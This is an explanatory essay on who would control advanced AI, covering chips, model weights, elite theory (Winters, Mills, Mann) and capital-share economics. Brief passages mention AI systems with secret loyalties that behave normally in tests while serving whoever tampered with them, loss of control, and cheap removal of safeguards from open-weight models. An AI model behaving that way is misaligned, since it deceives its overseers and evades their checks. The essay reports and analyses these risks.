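# Who would control advanced AI: political, corporate and economic elites and state restriction of access

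## What it means to control an advanced AI system

Control of advanced AI, a topic in AI governance, concerns who decides what the most capable AI systems do, who may use them, and who receives the money they earn. People who write about it worry that such systems will take over much of the work people do now, and that whoever commands them will then be able to act without many other people's support. They usually have in mind the very rich, the heads of large companies, and those who hold public office or command armed force. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt a definition from the sociologist Max Weber, describing power as an actor's ability to "secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others".

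### From chips to weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer, are familiar examples. Each is a neural network, a vast web of simple processing units. The model's weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. An automatic procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them in response to the model's mistakes until the model performs well on its training examples.

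The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, divides the development of an AI system into stages. Developers first collect and clean text, images and other data from across the internet. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they train the model further on chosen examples, reward the outputs they like and penalise the ones they dislike. This stage needs less computing power but a good deal of human labour. It matters a lot for control because it lets a developer decide what the model will help with, what it will refuse and whose instructions it will put first. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

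Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, called weights, which does nothing until someone loads it onto chips. Each answer from the model takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used in training, but so many people ask for answers at once that most AI computing power goes into running models, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). So with the same weights, a person with a handful of chips has the equivalent of a few very able assistants, while a company with several large data centres has the equivalent of a whole workforce.

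Few companies make or own those chips. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. The research group Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known developers, get almost all their computing power from cloud companies, which rent out the machines in their data centres.

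### Access by service and access by download

Most people use a frontier model through a website or an app. Businesses often use an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. In both cases the weights stay on machines that the developer owns or rents. The developer can see the requests, block some of them, replace the model overnight or close an account. Some developers also let customers adjust a model through the API, but the developers set the terms and keep the weights.

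A developer can instead publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. The developer then permanently gives up most of those powers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that hosting sites can take a model down, but nobody can recall the copies already made. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the US House's select committee on China, describes how a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without their users learning where it came from. The developer also loses much of its control over what the model refuses to do. NIST (2026), the US government's standards institute, warns in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. The House committee estimates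 that removing them costs a few thousand dollars in computing power.

Even if a developer keeps a model's weights private, others can reproduce much of its skill through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. The House committee says that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect outputs from American models for this purpose. The weights themselves could also be stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but casts doubt on whether AI data centres could keep out the best-equipped attackers.

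### Income rights and control rights

Control rights over an AI system are the power to decide how a model is trained, what it is used for, who may use it and when it is shut off. Income rights give their holder a share of the profits the system earns. Someone who owns a field usually both takes the crop and decides what to plant, but with AI systems the two kinds of rights often belong to different people.

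A company can earn a large income from an AI developer without controlling the developer's decisions. Willison (2026) quotes a filing in which the rocket company SpaceX discloses that, under an agreement of May 2026, Anthropic will pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for the use of its data centres. This payment is rent rather than a share of profits, and it does not entitle SpaceX to decide how Anthropic trains its models or which customers it accepts. SpaceX does have the cruder power to withdraw the data centres, since either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

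Stead and Hobbs describe a different way the two rights could separate. A developer might make its AI systems available to nearly everyone, leaving millions of users to decide what to do with them, and still capture almost all of the economic benefit.

A government can control an AI system without any claim on its profits. In June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights one day later. The US government had no comparable way to take GLM-5.2 away from the people who downloaded it.

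The table sets out who can do what at each point between the chip and the user.

| Point in the chain | Powers available there | Who has them: closed model | Who has them: open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Refuse to sell or rent machines, switch them off, seize them | Chipmakers, cloud companies, and the state where the machines stand | The same, though small users can rely on their own hardware |
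| Training | Decide what the model helps with, what it refuses and whom it obeys | The developer | The developer at first, then anyone with a copy and some chips |
| Weights | Copy, run or delete the model | The developer, and any thief | Anyone, except that nobody can delete every copy |
| Service to users | Watch use, filter requests, set prices, cut people off | The developer and its resellers, sometimes on a government's orders | Whoever hosts a copy for others; nobody, for a copy that people run themselves |

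Seizure is the power in which states have the clearest advantage. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives four reasons why chips are easier to govern than the other inputs to AI: outsiders can detect large numbers of them, owners can keep others from using them, officials can count them, and only a few firms can make them. Data, algorithms and trained models lack these properties because they can be copied at almost no cost. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats access to advanced chips as a key way to influence AI development.

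A government that sends police to seize a data centre gets the machines. To operate the AI system, it also needs the weights, which the developer may hold elsewhere too, and probably the help of engineers who know how to run and update the model. Without these, it can still stop other people from using the model there. Stopping a system is much easier than directing it, but arguments about who "controls" AI often treat the two as the same.

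### Why power has needed other people

Owners and rulers already have money, police and computers. The argument for expecting something new from AI is about labour.

1. To do large things, owners and rulers have needed many people to work, fight and administer for them.
2. Those people can refuse, and the possibility of refusal limits what owners and rulers can do.
3. AI will be able to do the work in their place.
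4. AI will obey whoever commands it.
5. So whoever commands AI will escape that limit.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an article from a career-advice nonprofit, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Somebody has to persuade all these people that the work is good, or at least tolerable. Governments have also had a reason to look after their populations, since healthy and contented people produce more, pay more tax and rebel less. That reason would weaken if AI companies came to supply most of a state's revenue.

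Stead and Hobbs describe two levels at which leaders depend on other people. A head of state relies on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might join a coup, and a chief executive similarly relies on a board and senior managers. Leaders have also depended on ordinary people, who have had leverage through their labour, spending, military service and everyday compliance with officials. Loyal AI systems could replace people at both levels.

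The need for cooperation has not been a strong enough check on power to give most people a free government. By 80,000 Hours' count, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Dictators have usually found enough soldiers and clerks. 80,000 Hours also mentions coups in which a few battalions succeeded because they persuaded the rest of the army not to intervene. But the plotters still had to persuade those other soldiers, who could have refused. The record supports only the modest claim that the need for cooperation has made some uses of power harder and a few impossible.

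Machines have also shifted power before. According to 80,000 Hours, the printing press helped move power from the church towards city merchants, and factory machinery moved it from landowners to capitalists. Each invention replaced some kinds of work but left people with plenty of other work to bargain with. The argument about AI depends on AI replacing many kinds of work at once.

### Two assumptions: ability and obedience

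It is still unclear whether AI can do all this work. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could perform all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance that it would automate all human occupations only by 2116. The two questions sound similar, yet the answers are 69 years apart, which is a good reason not to rely on either. The survey also predates the models of 2026.

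A better test than full automation may be whether AI can replace the people whose refusal to cooperate would hurt those in power. Prison guards and infantry soldiers do physical work, so replacing them takes robots or drones as well as a capable model. If AI did nearly everything except a few jobs such as repairing power stations and running chip factories, the technicians who still did those jobs might have more leverage than before.

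Most of the debate about elites assumes that AI systems will obey the people who build or buy them, but they might not obey at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In such a scenario, it would matter little who had built or bought the systems.

Control of an AI system could fail in a way that benefits somebody. 80,000 Hours discusses military AI trained to be loyal to a head of state personally instead of to the law, and systems with secret loyalties, which behave normally in tests while serving the company or official that tampered with them. A general whose soldiers are AI systems would therefore depend on whoever trained them, much as rulers once depended on their officers. This gives developers an advantage over those who only buy or command their systems,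 at least until the buyers can inspect and retrain the models themselves. A developer could also train systems to refuse unlawful orders, which would preserve some of the check that officers placed on rulers, unless someone with access to the weights later trained the refusals out.

### The position in December 2026

American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI, which combines results from many tests into a single index of capability. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months. These comparisons leave out the stronger models that companies have not released.

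The gap between closed and open-weight models is similar in size. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at four months overall in May 2026. In October, it put the gap at six to seven months for cyber skills, the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The best open-weight model on the October measure was Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

The House committee is more alarmed and says the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. Its evidence is an American developer's September 2026 report that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model held back from general release five months earlier as too dangerous. That gap is close to Epoch AI's figure of six or seven months. The length of the lead seems to have changed less than what a freely available model can do at the end of it.

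Another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, was further behind the most capable American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government institutes, measured how far several models got in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

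A lead of a few months could prove trivial or decisive. 80,000 Hours expects that if commercial competition stays strong, ordinary customers will keep getting better models, which would spread the benefits. If one developer automates AI research first, its lead might grow faster than rivals can close it. Chips are distributed much less evenly than models. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and their share had been falling.

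## Economic elites and power elites: where the difference lies

A person might gain power over AI by owning much of it, by running a company that builds it, or by governing the country where the data centres are. Scholars have long disagreed about whether these are different kinds of power or all ultimately come from wealth. The answer matters in practice because a heavy tax on fortunes would reduce a billionaire investor's power but not a general's.

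### Power from wealth

In *Oligarchy* (2011), Jeffrey Winters, a political scientist at Northwestern University, defines economic elites narrowly and calls their members oligarchs. They are people who "command and control massive concentrations of material resources" and can use them to defend or enhance their personal wealth or exclusive social position (quoted in La Vie des idées' review of the book). The word "personal" excludes a finance minister, who controls more money than most billionaires, because the money belongs to the state and the minister loses it on leaving the job. Winters also insists in *Oligarchy in the U.S.A* (In These Times) that oligarchs are people, never corporations.

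Winters calls other unusually powerful people elites. Oxfam America's *Extreme Inequality and Oligarchy* summarises the category as people with powerful positions in government, corporations, the military or other organisations. Winters also includes people with a mass following. In FORO's interview *Beyond Elites* (2025), he names Gandhi and Martin Luther King alongside dictators, warlords and the heads of drug cartels. A person can be both an oligarch and a member of an elite, such as a tycoon who becomes president or a president who gets rich in office.

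Winters puts Gandhi and a drug lord in one category and billionaires in another because he thinks wealth supplies a motive as well as a means. Anyone with a great fortune has a reason to protect it, whereas generals, union leaders and preachers share no such aim. Winters and Page (2009), in *Oligarchy in the United States?*, also argue that oligarchs can prevail without holding office, conspiring or even taking much part in politics. They can pay lawyers, accountants and lobbyists to act for them.

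In *Oligarchy and Democracy* (The American Interest, 2011), Winters tries to measure how unequal this kind of power is. He sets the average material position of the bottom 90% of Americans at 1 and expresses everyone else's as a multiple of it. People just above the 90th percentile of income score between 4 and 7. The weakest oligarchs score at least 125, and the richest score just over 10,000 by income or 30,000 by wealth. Winters knows of no exact formula for converting these scores into political power, and he does not think that a score of 10,000 means 10,000 times the power.

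His best evidence that wealth is a separate kind of power comes from the early history of the American income tax. When Congress introduced the tax in 1913, only the top 1% of earners had to pay it, and the top rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Many of the rich resisted by not filing returns. In 1921 they filed at 19% of the 1916 rate, and people who earned more than $1 million filed at 10%. Over the same decade the merely affluent, who could not afford to resist this way, filed 32% more. Congress cut taxes on the richest in 1921, 1924 and 1926 and moved much of the burden to the affluent. The recession of 1920–21 probably explains some of the drop in filing in 1921. But the affluent were educated and politically skilled, and they outnumbered the richest by about a hundred to one, so votes or persuasion can't easily explain why the burden moved to them.

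Winters argues that oligarchs have something close to a veto over threats to concentrated wealth, but that they disagree as much as everyone else on other issues, such as abortion or immigration. If he is right, rich investors would unite against a tax on AI profits but split over whether an AI system should refuse unlawful orders. A review in La Vie des idées questions whether the very rich are so divided on other issues. The little research on them suggests that their values differ from other people's, and a billionaire who takes up a cause will not always be opposed by another. The review also fairly objects that Winters often assumes rulers sought power to protect their wealth, when they may have sought wealth to protect their power.

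### Power from command

The sociologist C. Wright Mills (1956) argued in *The Power Elite* that nobody can be truly powerful without "access to the command of major institutions", by which he meant the large corporations, the state and the armed forces. The people at the top of all three make up his power elite.

Mills defined chief executives as those who hold the top two or three posts in each of the hundred or so largest companies. He called them the economic elite, but "corporate elite" is a clearer name, because their power comes with the job whether or not they own much of the company. His politicians and generals can both be called the "political elite", since their power comes from public office or command of armed force.

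By 1950, running a company had become a career in itself. Mills reports that 68% of top American executives had risen through corporate hierarchies, compared with 18% in 1870, while the share who were founders had fallen from 36% to 6%. Many AI companies still have a founder in charge, so in this respect the industry looks more like 1870 than 1950. Mills also discussed automation, quoting a *Business Week* forecast that executives would soon be "operating great mechanical organizations using fewer and fewer people".

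Mills's definitions suggest a sharper line between owners and managers than he drew. He counted "major owners" among the people with command, and he wrote that chief executives and the very rich "are not two distinct and clearly segregated groups". Executives took part of their pay in shares, while the great fortunes consisted of shares in the companies the executives ran.

Mills argued that power belongs to positions. He asked his readers to imagine the hundred wealthiest Americans without their institutional positions, staff, money or access to the media, and wrote that they would be powerless and poor. Because this experiment takes away money as well as positions, it can't show which of the two gave them power. A better experiment would take away the positions and leave the money, and Winters's oligarchs would then keep most of their power. Mills still has a point that wealth depends on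 institutions, since a billionaire's shares are worth something only while the company keeps running and courts enforce the owner's claim. Winters largely agrees. In his history, the rich once kept castles and private armies to defend their property, and gave them up when states began to protect it by law.

Mills preferred "power elite" to "ruling class" because "ruling class" implies that an economic class rules politically, and he wanted to leave that open. In Mills's account, the leading group has changed with the problems of the time. Corporations dominated American government after the Civil War, when senators and judges could be bought. Politicians led in the 1930s, when the main problem was the Depression, and generals gained most after 1945, when the main problem was war. AI could plausibly favour any of these groups, depending on whether people come to see it mainly as a product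 or as a weapon.

Michael Mann, in *The Sources of Social Power*, a multi-volume history that began in 1986, divides power more finely. He traces it to four sources:

- Ideological power comes from people's need for meaning and for shared norms and rituals.
- Economic power, in a summary from the University of Sussex's *Sources of power*, comes from organising how people extract, transform, distribute and consume the objects of nature.
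- Military power is the mobilisation of violence.
- Political power comes from the state's central regulation of a territory.

Mann thinks each source of power is partly independent of the others and none can determine the shape of a society alone. He separates military from political power because the people who run a state do not always control its soldiers. Ideological power does not fit clearly into a contest between economic and political elites, but it matters for AI because a developer that trains a popular model to treat some political views as reasonable and others as absurd has a little of the power that churches used to have.

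Mann also distinguishes authoritative power, in which someone gives a command and others knowingly obey, from diffused power, which constrains people without any command, as markets do. Investors mostly exert diffused power. If many of them sell a developer's shares, the developer will have more trouble raising money, but no investor has told it what to do. An executive who tells engineers to retrain a model uses authoritative power, as does an official who orders a company to cut off its foreign customers.

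### Five hard cases

People rarely fit one category. One example is Akbar Tandjung, an Indonesian party leader who became affluent in politics. Mietzner points out in *The Coalitions Presidents Make* (2023) that Winters calls him a full oligarch, then a middle one and finally a minor one. Mietzner attributes this inconsistency to Winters's definition, which covers people who merely have access to wealth as well as those who own it. He proposes calling people oligarchs only if they would not have their political influence without their wealth. Under that definition, Tandjung would count as a wealthy politician rather than an oligarch.

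Mietzner's test needs to specify when the person loses their fortune, because many people who would never have reached high office without one could lose it now and stay in office. For AI, it makes sense to ask whether someone would keep their power if they lost their fortune today, and whether they would keep it if they lost their post.

| Person | If the fortune vanished tomorrow | If the post vanished tomorrow | Main kind of power |
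|---|---|---|---|
| Billionaire with a passive stake in an AI company | Would lose nearly all influence | Has no post to lose | Economic |
| Chief executive with little equity | Would still direct training and access | Would lose control of the model at once | Corporate |
| Founder whose shares carry extra votes | Would keep command if the shares lost their value but kept their votes | Could usually replace the board and come back | Corporate |
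| Party official who supervises AI companies | Would still give orders | Would lose nearly everything | Political |
| Sheikh Tahnoon of Abu Dhabi | Would keep his offices and the state money that goes with them | Would keep his private wealth and family ties | Political and economic |

A billionaire who invests passively in an AI company has income rights but hardly any control rights. Such a person could fund a campaign against a tax on AI companies, and perhaps win, but could not direct what the company's model does. A chief executive has control rights but, at first, few income rights. Executives who take their pay in shares gradually build wealth from their position, so a corporate elite can become an economic elite while its members keep the same jobs.

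Founders are harder to classify as economic or power elites, because the same shares give them both wealth and control of the company. Control depends more on the shares' votes than on their price, so a founder could sell most of them and still run the company if the rest carried enough votes.

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan is the hardest of the five to classify. In 2025 he was the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the country's president. He also chaired the AI company G42, a large private business group and MGX, an investment fund with a stake in OpenAI. Much of the money he directs belongs to the state, and he directs it because of his offices and his family, though newspapers tend to call him a billionaire investor. Under Mietzner's definition he would not be an oligarch, because he would remain powerful without his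 private fortune. For the same reason, MGX's investments are not evidence that private wealth is gaining control of AI.

### Whether money buys the rest

Many people will see no point in sorting elites by where their power started if a billionaire can buy a senator's support and a general can retire to a company's board. In *Power at the National Level*, G. William Domhoff asks who has dominated the United States since 1776 and answers, "Those who have the money have the power."

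The best-known statistical evidence for this view is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They gathered 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about whether Americans favoured a specific change in national policy. For each question they estimated support among people at the median income and among those at the 90th percentile, whom they used as a stand-in for economic elites. They also scored the positions of major interest groups and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

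Gilens and Page then estimated each group's influence while holding the other two groups' preferences constant. With every measure on a scale from 0 to 1, the effect was 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for the average citizen, the last statistically indistinguishable from zero. The government adopted a change about 18% of the time when only a fifth of the affluent supported it, and 45% of the time when four-fifths did. Election Law Blog quotes their conclusion that when a majority of citizens disagrees with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally loses.

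Critics have weakened this result considerably. The preferences of average citizens and the affluent have a correlation of about 0.78, which makes it difficult to tell whose wishes the government followed. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to show that a model like this can fail to detect the influence of average citizens. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) reexamined the questions and found that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more often, 53% of the time compared with 47% for the middle class.

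Another weakness of the study, for the dispute between Winters and Mills, is that it measures neither of their elites. Someone at the 90th percentile of income is likely to be a well-paid professional. Such a person scores about 4 on Winters's index, far below the weakest oligarch, and belongs to the group that lost the fight over income tax in the 1920s. Gilens and Page did not measure what presidents, officials or generals wanted. Even if every number is right, the study compares the affluent with the average citizen and organised lobbies, so it does not show whether a rich person would prevail over a powerful official.

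Money and power can be converted into each other, but this does not show that money comes first. P2P Foundation's *Four Power Networks Theory of Michael Mann* argues from the same fact that no kind of power is primary, much as no form of energy is, because economic power can become political power and military power can conquer political power. The comparison with energy also suggests that conversion needs a mechanism and is incomplete, since turning heat into electricity takes a machine and loses some of the heat.

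Turning money into power also has costs, and often someone else can stop it. Indonesian presidents rely on tycoons to pay for party congresses, scholarships and private planes, and one politician told Mietzner that oligarchs are the "credit cards" of leaders. Aburizal Bakrie, an unpopular and uncharismatic businessman, used his fortune to become a minister and the head of a major party. But when he confronted the president, he lost his place in the inner circle, and his money could not protect him.

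Converting wealth into political power also takes time. Over ten years, a rich family can fund candidates, buy newspapers and change a tax code. But when the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company's investors could not use their money to change the decision that afternoon. The objection is strong if most important decisions about AI are slow, but much weaker if a few people can make decisive choices within days.

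One version of the objection does not depend on buying anything. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a scenario in which security concerns turn the leading AI companies into public-private partnerships inside the security state. Their owners, managers and official supervisors might then become a single group, and it would no longer matter much which of them had started with money. Carvalho presents this as part of an unlikely worst case. Recent American politics offers some evidence on each side. The heads of several large technology companies stood near Donald Trump at his 2025 inauguration, but by November 2026 the political theorist Hugo Drochon suggested in an ECPS interview, *The Concentration of Oligarchic Power Around Trump May Be Breaking Apart* (2026), that splits between Trump and Silicon Valley might restore competition among elites.

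### When wealth and command collide

If wealth and command are different, they should be effective in different circumstances, and to some extent they are. The rich did best in the American tax fight, where courts protected property, the dispute lasted for years and the government needed their cooperation to collect the money. Winters adds that the rich do worse in deep crises such as wars and depressions, when their usual ways of influencing government stop working and leaders consider policies that they would normally reject. A sudden change in what AI can do might be such a crisis.

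When a ruler is above the law, political power usually beats wealth. Winters writes in *Who will tame the oligarchs?* that Suharto, Indonesia's dictator for three decades until 1998, could ruin any tycoon, however rich. But almost all the tycoons outlasted him and went on to dominate the new democracy. Rich people have often been able to wait for a hostile ruler to die or lose office. If AI let a ruling group stay in power indefinitely, waiting would no longer work.

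The distinction matters most when people choose remedies. In *The Blind Spot*, his follow-up to *Oligarchy*, Winters recommends simpler tax codes, financial transparency, stronger revenue agencies and campaign finance reform, according to Prospect. These measures would reduce what a passive billionaire can do, but they would barely affect a chief executive with little equity and would not affect a party official at all. The useful remedies for those two are checks on their power to give orders, such as a board that can dismiss the executive, courts that can overrule the official, or a rule that several people must approve any change to whose instructions a model follows.

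The two sets of remedies depend on each other more than this suggests, because a tax on wealth works only if officials enforce it. Prospect retells a case from *The Blind Spot* in which a US tax investigator obtained the secret client list of a bank in the Bahamas in 1973. Donald Alexander, the tax lawyer whom Richard Nixon had just chosen to run the revenue service, cut its intelligence budget and went after the agents involved. In less than four years he stopped all but one of 483 criminal tax cases against rich Americans. A court or committee able to overrule Alexander might have kept those cases going, which a higher tax rate would not have done.

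Elections do not reliably provide either kind of check. Winters contrasts Indonesia, where elections are free but the rich can buy the courts, with Singapore, where the legal system is strong but, in his judgement, there is no democracy. Singapore's courts can restrain a tycoon, but its voters have little chance of removing the ruling party.

A measure that reduces one kind of power can also increase the other. If a government nationalised an AI developer, the shareholders would lose their profits, but the officials who control the police would also control the model weights and the data centres.

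## Would the owners of capital control advanced AI?

Chips, data centres and power stations are all things that people can buy, so wealth looks like a natural route to control of AI. In this debate, capital means everything productive other than labour, from a barber's chair to a data centre, along with the money that pays for it. The case for the owners of capital goes roughly like this:

1. AI and robots will do nearly all the work that people now do for pay.
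2. Nearly all income will then go to the owners of capital, because there will be little reason to pay wages.
3. A small number of people own most of the capital.
4. With AI workers for hire, money will buy results that today depend on other people's talent and consent.
5. So the people who are rich when AI replaces labour will decide what happens afterwards.

Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, develop most of the economic argument in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, explains why powerful organisations might stop looking after people they no longer need. None of these writers defends the conclusion exactly as stated. Trammell and Patel are mainly interested in who will own things, and they think democracy could survive. Drago and Laine worry about states as much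 as about rich individuals. The stronger conclusion is still the one to test, because it is about control.

### Would income move from workers to owners?

Machines that help workers can raise wages along with profits, and for a long time they have. Capital's share of income in rich countries has fluctuated between 20% and 40%, and workers have received the rest. Adding capital can push that share up or down, depending on how easily machines replace people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of using machines, firms use about σ% more machinery per worker.

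A standard model, the constant-elasticity production function, treats σ as fixed:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much capital counts. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = K^a L^(1−a).) In a competitive market, each input earns what its last unit adds to output. If k is capital per worker, capital's share of income is then:

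s = ak^ρ / (ak^ρ + 1 − a)

Suppose the weight is 0.4 and capital per worker rises from 1 to 100. At the start, k^ρ equals 1 for any ρ, so owners get 40% of income. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and k^ρ rises to 10, which makes the owners' share 4/4.6, or about 87%. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and k^ρ falls to 0.01, which makes their share 0.004/0.604, or less than 1%. The table shows the other effects of this hundredfold increase in capital per worker.

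| σ | Capital's share of income | Output per worker | Wage | Total income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 1.7 times as high | 2.7 times as high | 97% lower |
| 1 | 40% | 6.3 times as high | 6.3 times as high | 6.3 times as high |
| 2 | 87% | 21 times as high | 4.6 times as high | 46 times as high |

Owners of capital can get poorer by accumulating more of it. Trammell and Patel give the example of a few people who own all the oases in a desert and can charge a great deal for water. If they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell but earn less from it. Similarly, owners of machines can earn less by adding more of them when there aren't enough workers to use them.

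Wages rise in every row of the table. Workers are better off when σ is 2 than when it is 0.5, even though they end up with only 13% of the income. A collapse in labour's share therefore need not make anyone poor, but it does mean that the economy depends much less on workers, which matters more for a question about power.

Wages can fall when people and machines are interchangeable. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models work that people and AI can do equally well. As long as firms use both, the wage for that work equals the price of the AI that does it, so if that price falls by 90%, the wage does too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) sketches a path on which wages grow for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, so early wage growth would be weak evidence about later wages.

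Almost all the historical evidence suggests that σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is low. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital in the US economy does not readily replace labour. Among countries with the most advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also concentrated on saving labour, which suggests that labour was the bottleneck. By contrast, in an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 robots that could do the same work, making the robots 1% better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% better.

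The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that capital has long been a good substitute for labour, so the wealth gap between the rich and everyone else tends to widen unless wars or other shocks intervene. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past but will be true in the future. The two claims are consistent because σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, depends on the technology, and a robot that can do a carpenter's whole job is a different technology from a hammer.

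Their condition is demanding, though, because every good and service must have a machine-made version that buyers accept as a fairly close substitute. If AI can do nearly everything, but people cannot or will not replace humans in some important kinds of work, spending will shift towards those kinds as everything else gets cheaper, and labour's share of income could rise rather than fall.

Capital's share of income has risen to as much as 44% in American business outside farming, slightly above its old range, but one rise of this size could have many causes and does not settle whether the owners of capital would control advanced AI. In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, Trammell discusses how to measure whether capital is starting to reproduce itself. Factories that could build more factories without workers would be much better evidence than a rise of a few points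 in capital's share.

### Who would own the capital?

Wealth is much more concentrated than income. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. It is probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies, since the wealthiest 1% of Americans own 54% of them and the bottom half own 1%.

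Shares matter more than houses for control of advanced AI, because an ordinary house adds nothing to the production of chips, robots or electricity. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Startups are even harder for most people to own, because they usually raise money from founders, employees and large private investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now.

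If all income came from capital, and everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a very high level. Trammell and Patel use a Gini coefficient of 0.95 as an illustration. The highest on record for income is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Some people expect the distribution to freeze at that point. They reason that everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers, so every fortune would grow at the same pace, as Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises. Trammell and Patel expect the gaps to keep widening, because the rich save more of their income and can get into investments that are closed to others, even those with good advice.

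The owners of AI companies would not necessarily be the ones who gain. Most of the growth that railways made possible went to people who traded the goods carried by rail, and relatively little went to the railways' owners. The sociologist Tholen (2026) makes a related point about AI and graduate jobs in *From human capital to asset ownership*, arguing that the outcome depends on who can collect the returns from AI as well as on what AI can do.

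Goldstein and Salib's *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) gives detailed reasons to doubt that AI developers will be able to collect so much. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two could. Goldstein and Salib argue that training costs are too small compared with the market to make AI a natural monopoly, even though training a leading model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap. They estimate that training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion, when OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue for 2025.

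Goldstein and Salib's stronger argument is that catching up becomes cheap. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost a rival $125 million in two years. Performance also improves slowly with computing power, so a rival can spend far less and still come close. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million. That sum excludes earlier research, but Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI's figure does too. A developer can charge monopoly prices only for capabilities that freely available models lack.

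They also don't expect the biggest developer to win by collecting the most data from its users, as a social network might. Developers now improve their models largely by letting them practise on difficult problems in virtual environments where a computer can check the answers, and good engineers can build these environments without a billion users.

Goldstein and Salib make a good case against a permanent monopoly on models, but it weakens the argument about capital less. If competition forces AI developers to sell at cost, the savings go to their customers, and under full automation the largest customers would be other companies with rich shareholders. Money would also go to the owners of scarce inputs. Goldstein and Salib set aside the markets for chips, cloud computing and electricity, but ownership of computing power is far more concentrated than the ability to train a good model.

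A monopoly on AI might even slow the replacement of workers, because the single producer modeled in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* restricts supply to keep the price up. A government could then tax away the monopoly profits or hold the price at its competitive level. Breaking up a monopoly would spread the gains from AI more widely, but in this model it would also bring automation sooner.

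Goldstein and Salib also sketch a future in which AI companies have huge revenues, thin profit margins and no monopoly power. These companies reduce wealth inequality but are still immensely powerful. If that is possible, knowing who will earn the money from AI does not tell us who will control it.

### What money could buy

Even very rich people struggle to turn money into results. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX. Blue Origin was better funded for most of its history, but SpaceX has achieved far more. Outstanding engineers are rare, hard for an outsider to recognise and often more attached to a project than to a salary, so an investor who offers them more money can still lose them.

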